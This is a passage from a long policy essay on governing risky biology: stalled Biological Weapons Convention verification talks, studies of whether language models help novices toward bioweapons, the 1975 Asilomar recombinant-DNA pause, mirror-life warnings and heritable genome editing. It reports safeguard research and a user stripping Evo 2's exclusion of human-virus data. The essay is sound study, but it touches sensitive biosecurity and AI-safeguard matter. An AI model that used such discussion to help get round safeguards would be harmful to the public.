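Governments had already accepted verification for chemical weapons when they failed to agree on it for biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects declared factories and has watched members destroy their stocks. The United States destroyed the last declared stock in 2023.

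Inspection did not stop every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, and no member has ever demanded a surprise "challenge" inspection, which the treaty allows. But the treaty's organisation had trained staff who gathered evidence and eventually named the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks. The BWC has only a small support unit, which has no power to investigate.

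A ban on biological weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, even if every government accepted inspections. A militarily important chemical arsenal requires large quantities of known substances, so inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Germs multiply, so inspectors can learn little from the amount in a freezer about how much its owner could have later. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme would. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature, and hospitals and public health laboratories have good reasons to keep them. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a site's staff, budget, security and publications fit its stated purpose, and two honest inspectors could disagree about that more easily than about a quantity of chemicals.

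### The working group since 2022

In December 2022, after about twenty years of deadlock, the members returned to verification and set up a working group on strengthening the convention, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* reported. At the same conference, Russia repeated its charge that the United States and Ukraine ran secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, for which it had produced no evidence. Disputes over such allegations kept the members from agreeing on a review of how they had carried out the treaty, according to GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, but they still agreed to further talks.

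The group had sixty working days over four years to cover seven subjects, including verification. It also had to design one body to advise members on scientific developments and another to organise help for poorer countries. The help matters because the convention obliges members to share biology for peaceful purposes but, as *BWC Article X* (2025) explains, with no protocol or institution each member decides for itself what that requires. Importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporters insist on deciding alone what might contribute to a weapon. The talks were mostly bargaining. Delegates even rearranged paragraphs so that the decisions on the two bodies would mirror each other, and Guthrie noticed that argument over wording had replaced earlier discussion of what scientific advice was for.

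The December 2025 session ended with about half of the draft report agreed. Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had accepted in years of discussion. Russia had objected since 2022 to how observers might take part in the convention's annual meetings. Its objections stopped the members from adopting rules of procedure, so the meetings could do little except set dates.

In February 2026, delegates split over whether every verification measure must be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Some thought a mixture of binding and voluntary measures might work. Insisting on binding measures can show seriousness, but it can also delay every practical step until the members finish a treaty. Delegates also disagreed about whether annual meetings should be able to make substantive decisions, or only the review conferences,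 usually held every five years.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the American delegation also delayed agreement. It opposed letting the aid body take money from donors outside the membership, such as the European Union, although every other speaker was in favour. It was also the only delegation not to join a consensus on how to choose scientific experts, and it questioned the words "legally binding". A year earlier, President Trump had promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead on enforcing the convention (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*).

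The high percentage is provisional, because agreement on a paragraph lapses if the members do not adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, delegates publicly rejected some of the text they had accepted in private. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Five days of talks remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the 2027 review conference. If that conference only starts a further process, the results may have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

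Even complete success would not produce inspectors, because the draft report only proposes another working group to discuss verification. Some delegates now ask whether another forum would do better. The Geneva Protocol is an obvious candidate, at least for investigating alleged attacks. The UN Secretary-General can already order such investigations under rules approved in 1990. In October 2026 eighteen countries, including Russia, China and Iran, asked him to review those rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules are old enough to need revision, but a review would also give governments that fear an investigation a chance to weaken them.

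### What AI changes

The working group's chairman opened the August session by pointing to viruses not found in nature that researchers had designed with AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Stanford University and the Arc Institute had announced sixteen working ones, all of which infect bacteria, not people. AI design tools might help a skilled team do something new. A separate worry is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might give untrained people access to a known danger.

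The best evidence about untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for steps in making a virus, without using a dangerous one. All participants could search the internet, and about half could also use leading language models with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

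Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out a useful amount of help. Of the people with the models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without, though this gap could be due to chance. People with the models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the results after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

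The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within two months, but much weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. Some of the failure that looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore due to bad advice, which newer models may already give less often. Nobody has yet shown in a laboratory how much difference that makes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

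Developers run their own tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. The company then switched on stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training obtain such a weapon. Several other developers did the same in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Failing to rule out a danger justifies caution, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Writing a plan also doesn't require materials, equipment or practical skill.

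The AI company Reflection used a similar planning exercise before it released its Beam model, but compared Beam with an existing rival, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concedes that the exercise was too small for statistical significance, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one is also the wrong way to decide how much risk is acceptable. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing.

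Hong and colleagues tested how people performed hands-on laboratory work with older models, while the companies test plans made with newer ones. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would give governments more useful evidence than another round of company tests on plans. The new trial should also include people with some training, since they are better able to notice a wrong answer.

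The BWC was written for governments, which could also use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking several attempts by scientists to use its models in research that could contribute to such weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting published by Enikos. If so, a private company may have seen signs of a breach that no inspector has the right to look for. The requests alone cannot show whether there was a breach, since vaccine research can prompt the same questions. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that chatbots had so far had a fairly limited effect on the risk, but that models built specially for biology could change this.

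### Proposals for rules on AI and biology

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons and a ban on companies letting their customers do so. The first ban would add little for governments, because the BWC already forbids biological weapons regardless of the tools used to make them. The BWC also requires each member to prevent such work on its territory, so governments could impose the second ban on their companies now. They have not agreed on what a company must test, whom it must tell about a suspicious request, or who checks that it has complied.

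Company rules would also not cover many of the specialised tools. Most biological AI models are open-weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's knowledge. The research organisation RAND therefore wants several layers of protection, including limits on access and checks on the materials a weapon would need.

Synthetic DNA is one place for such checks, since a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives called for stricter controls on its manufacture, and the United States has since imposed new rules on orders, according to Homeland Security Newswire. National rules leave a gap, because a buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in another, and careful firms lose business to careless ones. Governments that want screening therefore have good reason to prefer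 a common standard, and they could agree on one without solving the harder problem of inspecting one another's laboratories.

In 2025, Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system for verifying the BWC. Software could compare a country's declarations with its publications and trade records and flag inconsistencies, which would make the annual declarations in the 2001 draft more useful than they would have been at the time. It could not detect a laboratory that left no trace in those records. Governments would also have to agree on who builds the system and what happens when it flags one of them.

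The scientific advisory body in the working group's draft would be a more modest step. Delegates agreed in August that it should report to members every year. That is slow for AI, because the models in Hong and colleagues' trial had newer competitors by the time the results appeared, six months after the last session. But if no delegation blocks the body in December, its yearly reports would still be much more frequent than a review every five years.

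## Scientists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have more than once halted a line of their own research before any government told them to. The best-known halt began in 1974 and was on work with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up this DNA copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the foreign piece codes for.

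Worry about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971. He intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was partly judging rules he had administered himself.

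### The letter and the conference

By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA easy, and scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they and four others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger or found a way to contain it. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

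The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the technique and had a lot to lose. Cohen had been less willing at first. When he heard that nobody from his field had attended the April meeting, he threatened to write a rival letter, and Berg invited him to sign.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg finalised the list of participants himself. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers spoke, but no organisation sent representatives. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

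Agreement looked unlikely for most of the week. When a working group presented a long scheme of restrictions, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without such a scheme. Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked how many of the group's members had handled germs that cause them, and the members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. This was a serious weakness because the main question was how likely an altered bacterium was to infect people.

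The solution was to match containment to risk. Scientists would do experiments that seemed harmless on an open bench and more worrying ones in closed laboratories with filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for a second layer of protection by using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. One group of researchers stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus by morning. Brenner's idea changed the argument because it gave people who wanted to resume work a way to reduce the danger instead of only denying it.

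Legal concerns finally brought the scientists to agreement. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained how the courts might hold researchers liable for an accident. One of them, Roger Dworkin, mentioned in passing that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, the scientists then resolved to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. That evening they had learned what might happen to them if they failed to agree, but nothing new about whether the experiments were dangerous.

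The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to a show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted in favour because, without time to think everything through, he could not be wholly negative.

The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (a sealed laboratory). They also set levels for how thoroughly researchers had to disable the bacterium, and stronger protection of one kind could partly make up for weaker protection of the other. For DNA from primates, researchers needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with a more thoroughly disabled bacterium.

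Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended an open NIH meeting that December on loosening the guidelines. The NIH first substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and exempted most experiments from them over the following years.

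### What the scientists left out

Admirers of Asilomar rightly praise its speed, researchers' respect for its rules and the way the rules loosened as evidence came in. The conference met seven months after the letter. Researchers generally followed the rules, but in early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and began again.

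None of the feared accidents happened. Fredrickson argues that this should not count in judging the conference, because nobody could have known it in 1975. He is right about the decision, but the pause deserves only limited credit for the outcome, since the experiments would probably have been safe anyway. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely cautioned in *On Asilomars* that a couple of examples are too few to show whether the method works.

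Critics object mainly to the agenda and the guest list. The organisers excluded biological weapons, which many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But the leaders of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme intended to use the new genetic techniques. The conference also set aside the ethics of altering human genes. Five Soviet scientists attended, and their spokesman accepted the conclusions and said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

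On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists. It asked for the moratorium to continue until the public took part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, later suggested that the organisers could have asked health, environmental and workplace-safety organisations to nominate participants, but he conceded that they might then have lost control of the issues.

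The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Biologists can estimate how long a weakened bacterium survives and revise the estimate later. They have no special skill in deciding whether people should redesign their descendants, and a meeting of three and a half days would not have settled that question. But leaving the public out only postponed the wider argument. For several years afterwards, opponents fought the research in town meetings, state legislatures, Congress and the courts.

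### The citizens of Cambridge

One of these fights took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new P3 laboratory. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to mix supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens. He refused because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of biologists, but biologists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. He chose residents with different backgrounds, including a nun who worked for a hospital's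 board, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a public health nurse and a physician specialising in infectious diseases. Krimsky, who taught at nearby Tufts University, also served.

The board worked through the autumn, questioned scientists on both sides and reported in January 1977. It recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra rules. According to The Harvard Crimson, the board won praise from two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research: George Wald, who opposed it, and Matthew Meselson, who had earlier argued against American germ weapons. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council adopted the board's proposals. The vote was unanimous, and the mayor's attempt at a ban failed.

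The council, which had split 5 to 4 in July, was united by February. The board may have changed some councillors' minds, or it may have given them a safe way to approve what they already favoured. People without scientific training had learned the subject well enough to satisfy experts who disagreed with one another. They also noticed that the scientists had neglected laboratory technicians, the people most likely to be infected by anything that escaped. The National Library of Medicine notes that the city's rules went beyond the NIH's by putting technicians' representatives on the universities' safety committees.

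The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules offered stability, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). But the board's example answers only one criticism of Asilomar. Sullivan had asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, so the board, like Asilomar, had little reason to consider weapons or the future of human heredity.

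### A danger that does not exist yet

Scientists could already splice genes when they stopped to think about doing so, but they have started thinking about mirror life at least a decade before anyone is likely to create it.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form throughout. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to switch together. But a laboratory might eventually build a mirror bacterium.

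The worry is that nothing would stop a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Much of the food around it would also have the wrong handedness, but it might live on nutrients that have none. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries set out these risks in the *Science* paper *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

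Much of this is conjecture. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the article. According to the Russian-language news site KZ24, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. But the argument for stopping does not require certainty, because the expected benefits are small and a release could be irreversible. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body, without a living mirror cell. A laboratory that built in safeguards also could not stop a later one from removing them.

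The warning is also one of the clearest cases of reasoning changing the minds of people who had something to lose. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* recounts that at a 2018 workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, nobody objected to the idea of making mirror cells, and the foundation then funded groups to work towards them. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, but they signed the warning after specialists in immunology and ecology went through the consequences with them. Most of the signers were at first sceptical of the danger.

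Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and said funders should refuse to pay for it. They also wanted preliminary work to stop at the point of making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on most research into single mirror molecules or on ordinary synthetic cells.

### Where the line should be

Conferences in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere discussed the proposal in 2025. In September the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that several signers of the warning advise. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions and no agreed finding, so they are not an endorsement of the warning.

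The participants disagreed about the threat and where to stop. James Smith, of the fund, wanted work to halt at unambiguous technical milestones while people weighed the evidence. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be the red line. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, so this line would come earlier than the ones in *Science*. Romy Chakraborty, an environmental microbiologist, thought it was too early to choose any measures. Others expected natural obstacles to prevent anyone from making a living mirror cell.

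An earlier line leaves more difficult steps between a permitted experiment and a forbidden organism, but it also forbids tools that drug developers might want. Participants proposed testing how immune systems respond to selected mirror molecules, though such tests can provide only part of the evidence needed. After Asilomar, researchers learned about risk by doing the safer experiments first and relaxing the rules as the results came in. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether a mirror bacterium spreads, so a ban on mirror life may have to last much longer and rest on weaker evidence.

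International bodies have mostly urged caution. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, BBC Science Focus reported. The advisers called for a global forum to define red lines, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. The article also lists funders that have refused to support the work and a joint statement by American and Chinese policy institutes.

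*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, 2026) advised the US government to start on legislation and treaties now, because both take years. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules and for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026. None of these statements binds a government, so for now restraint depends on funders and the scientists themselves. The signers of the warning believe that nobody is currently trying to make a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

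### Why the pauses held, and what AI lacks

Scientists gave up little by observing the 1974 pause. It covered two kinds of experiment and lasted less than a year, and they expected to resume the work. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another. The laboratories also depended on public funding. The NIH supported laboratories in Europe as well as the United States, and France's state research agency imposed the moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974.

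Academic biologists also had little to gain from breaking the pause. They earn credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. In terms of the earlier payoff example, racing alone was worth little, and each laboratory could be fairly confident that the others were holding back. The Soviet weapons scientists did not want this kind of credit, and they ignored the pause. In 2018 a single researcher ignored a similar understanding about heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants inherit.

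Money weakened these conditions within a few years. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no federal funds. Most of these companies followed the rules voluntarily, but by the time they could expect large profits, the NIH was already loosening them. If the evidence had supported stricter rules instead, the NIH would have had to tighten them for an industry it did not fund.

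Mirror life still meets most of the conditions. The Scientist cites an estimate that making a mirror bacterium would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, a sum few groups could raise without a major funder noticing. There is no product to sell. A government that believes the warning would also gain nothing by making one first, since the organism could kill that government's own citizens and crops. This resembles the American decision to give up germ weapons in 1969, but with mirror life one laboratory anywhere could cause the whole disaster, so a ban has to hold everywhere.

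Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, meets only the first condition, and only in part. Few companies can afford to train such models. But their money comes from investors and customers, so no public agency can stop the work by withholding a grant. They already sell what they build, so a pause would immediately reduce their income. They keep many of their methods secret, and a company could profit from a forbidden training run without publishing it. Governments also see military value in the technology. People who cite Asilomar when calling for an AI slowdown would therefore need something else, probably law and inspection, to replace the funders' control and the habit of publication.

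In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar to mark the anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists AI as one of the five themes. The guests were more varied than in 1975, with artists, social scientists and campaigners among them, but the organisers still selected them and closed the meeting to others, as the critical group Inf'OGM complained.

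The meeting ended without a common statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of attendees. This low threshold allowed participants to publish many concerns, but it left funders and governments without a common text like the one the NIH adopted in 1975. The campaign group Biosafety Now reported agreement on red lines for biological weapons and mirror life, but not for AI.

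The AI groups did produce proposals. One wanted different rules for each stage of a biological AI tool's life, from accessing data to making physical molecules. Another discussed Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences from across the living world. Its developers had left out viruses known to infect humans. Within a month of publication, a user had added such data and posted the altered model online, Rice University reports.

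The resulting entreaty suggests graded levels of access to data, modelled on the safety levels that grew out of the first Asilomar conference, and confidential records of orders for synthetic molecules. Its drafters accepted that graded access alone would not be enough. In the entreaty's abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg concedes that many of the safeguards under discussion do not exist yet or lack adequate testing. The analogy with laboratories is also imperfect, because an open-weight model has no physical containment like the doors and filters an inspector can check in a P3 laboratory.

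## Heritable genome editing: summits, a breach and calls for a moratorium

European governments opened a treaty on human rights in medicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, about fifteen years before researchers had a cheap and accurate tool for changing genes. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, as quoted in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, allows doctors to alter a person's genome to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, but only if they don't aim to change the genome of that person's descendants.

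Governments gave up little by signing, because nobody could yet do what they were banning. But the ban remained in place after the technology arrived. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the convention, began to re-examine Article 13 in 2015 and decided in 2021 that it needed only clarification (Center for Genetics and Society, *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, 2022). Britain and Germany never signed the convention, but both ban the practice under their own laws.

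The members of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) as a moral commitment with no legal force. It rejects cloning people as contrary to human dignity, but on heritable changes it only asks UNESCO's bioethics committee for advice. A second declaration, in 2005, asks states to give "due regard" to the effect of the life sciences on future generations, including their genetic make-up, but a government could accept that wording and still allow almost any heritable change.

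### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

In December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly created a committee to prepare a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which means producing a child with the same genes as a living or dead person. No government defended reproductive cloning. But it starts with making a cloned embryo, and so does therapeutic cloning, in which researchers take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, destroying it, and hope to grow tissue that suits a patient.

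Governments put forward two drafts. Costa Rica's, which the United States supported, banned all human cloning. Belgium's banned reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate therapeutic cloning, according to the United Nations record of the debate. Some states suggested banning reproductive cloning at once and discussing the rest later, but Costa Rica's side refused. Its refusal was consistent with the belief that an embryo is a human life, since a partial ban would have meant signing a treaty that let laboratories create cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them. By contrast, the nuclear powers could leave underground tests out of their 1963 treaty because neither side thought a partial ban was worse than none.

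In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Islamic states, proposed delaying the UN debate on a human cloning treaty by two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Belgium, Britain and China voted for the delay, and Costa Rica and the United States voted against it. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in November 2004 the diplomats gave up on a treaty. Marc Pecsteen, a Belgian negotiator, told Times Higher Education that they would instead look for general language that everyone could live with (*UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable*, 2004).

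On 8 March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and with protecting human life. Delegates then explained their votes and, according to the United Nations summary, appealed to life and dignity to defend opposing positions. Nigeria's representative called it a paradox to sacrifice one life to serve another. South Korea's argued that therapeutic cloning would reaffirm human dignity by relieving suffering. South Africa's thought the research protected human life and was therefore compatible with the declaration. Norway banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but voted against the text because it did not have everyone's support.

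Four years of talks changed hardly anyone's views on the embryo. They also left the states without the one rule they all wanted, a ban on reproductive cloning, and there is still no worldwide treaty against it.

### "Broad societal consensus"

Genome editing raised a similar question a decade later. CRISPR, which researchers adapted for editing in 2012, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. The gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. If doctors treat a patient by editing blood cells, for example, the patient's children won't inherit the change, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass it on to descendants. Editing can also cut the DNA in the wrong place or change only some of the embryo's cells.

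In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Paul Berg, with whom he had organised the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee did not say who would decide whether that consensus existed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the summit was not designed to produce agreement even among its participants.

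In February 2017 a committee of the American academies dropped the condition of consensus and asked instead for continuing public participation. It concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases, after much more research and under strict oversight. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements, found that few other groups were willing to go that far. The German Ethics Council noted that the academies had moved from forbidding the practice until the risks were clear to allowing it if the risks became clearer.

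The second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, took the change further. Its organisers still thought clinical use irresponsible, but in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) they asked only for "attention to societal effects" and expected public acceptance to differ from country to country. They also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps by which a laboratory technique reaches patients. The third summit, in London in 2023, was more cautious about timing, and its committee declared heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023). But the committee's minimum conditions were reasonable safety, legal approval and rigorous oversight. It valued public debate as a way to resolve whether anyone should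 use the technology, but did not require agreement.

The organisers had good reason to doubt that consensus was attainable. *Human genome editing* argues that people may never agree on the moral status of embryos or on "tampering with nature", that this should not stop the process, and that people should have a real opportunity to be heard. This reasonably describes how democracies usually decide. But a person who has been heard may still lose. A consensus condition would have let that person hold the decision back, and the academies removed it without asking the people it protected.

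### What He Jiankui did

Two days before the Hong Kong summit opened, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had helped produce twin girls from edited embryos. He had used CRISPR to edit CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy of the gene and resist the virus. The fathers in his trial had HIV and the mothers did not.

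Clinics can already wash sperm to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, and the Shenzhen team did so. The edit could therefore only protect the girls from infection later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. The team's own data showed that one twin still had an intact copy of the gene. The changes also did not match the natural variant, so nobody knew what other effects they might have.

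He Jiankui did not think he was defying the scientific establishment. He told members of the summit committee that he had met the criteria of the 2017 report, and he had just published five ethical principles of his own. He was badly wrong about the criteria, which included a serious unmet need, the absence of reasonable alternatives and independent oversight. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged its ethics approval. The report left regulators to decide whether a trial met its criteria, but he never gave them the chance. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but they had no international office to report him to.

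Within a day, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work in a joint letter. The summit committee called the work irresponsible, citing secrecy and an "inadequate medical indication" among other faults. Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had evaded supervision and raised the money himself, so no public funder could have stopped him by withholding a grant. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

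The court had to rely on a general offence because China had banned the practice only in guidelines. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes that guidelines are harder to enforce than laws. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes reforms that leading Chinese ethicists proposed in *Nature* in 2019, including better monitoring and a register of research.

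The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked regulators in all countries to allow no further clinical work until people had properly considered the implications. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but the health ministry soon called such work premature and cited the WHO's position. Rebrikov needed official permission and did not get it. The WHO's statement probably helped by giving the regulator a respectable reason to refuse. In 2021 the committee recommended an international register of trials and a confidential way to report suspicious ones, but it left the decision on heritable editing to states.

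### A moratorium or a regulated path

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who both invented CRISPR methods, and some signatories of the 2015 statement. Berg also signed the call, forty-five years after his letter on recombinant DNA. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) presented the call as a response to the failure of the 2015 statement.

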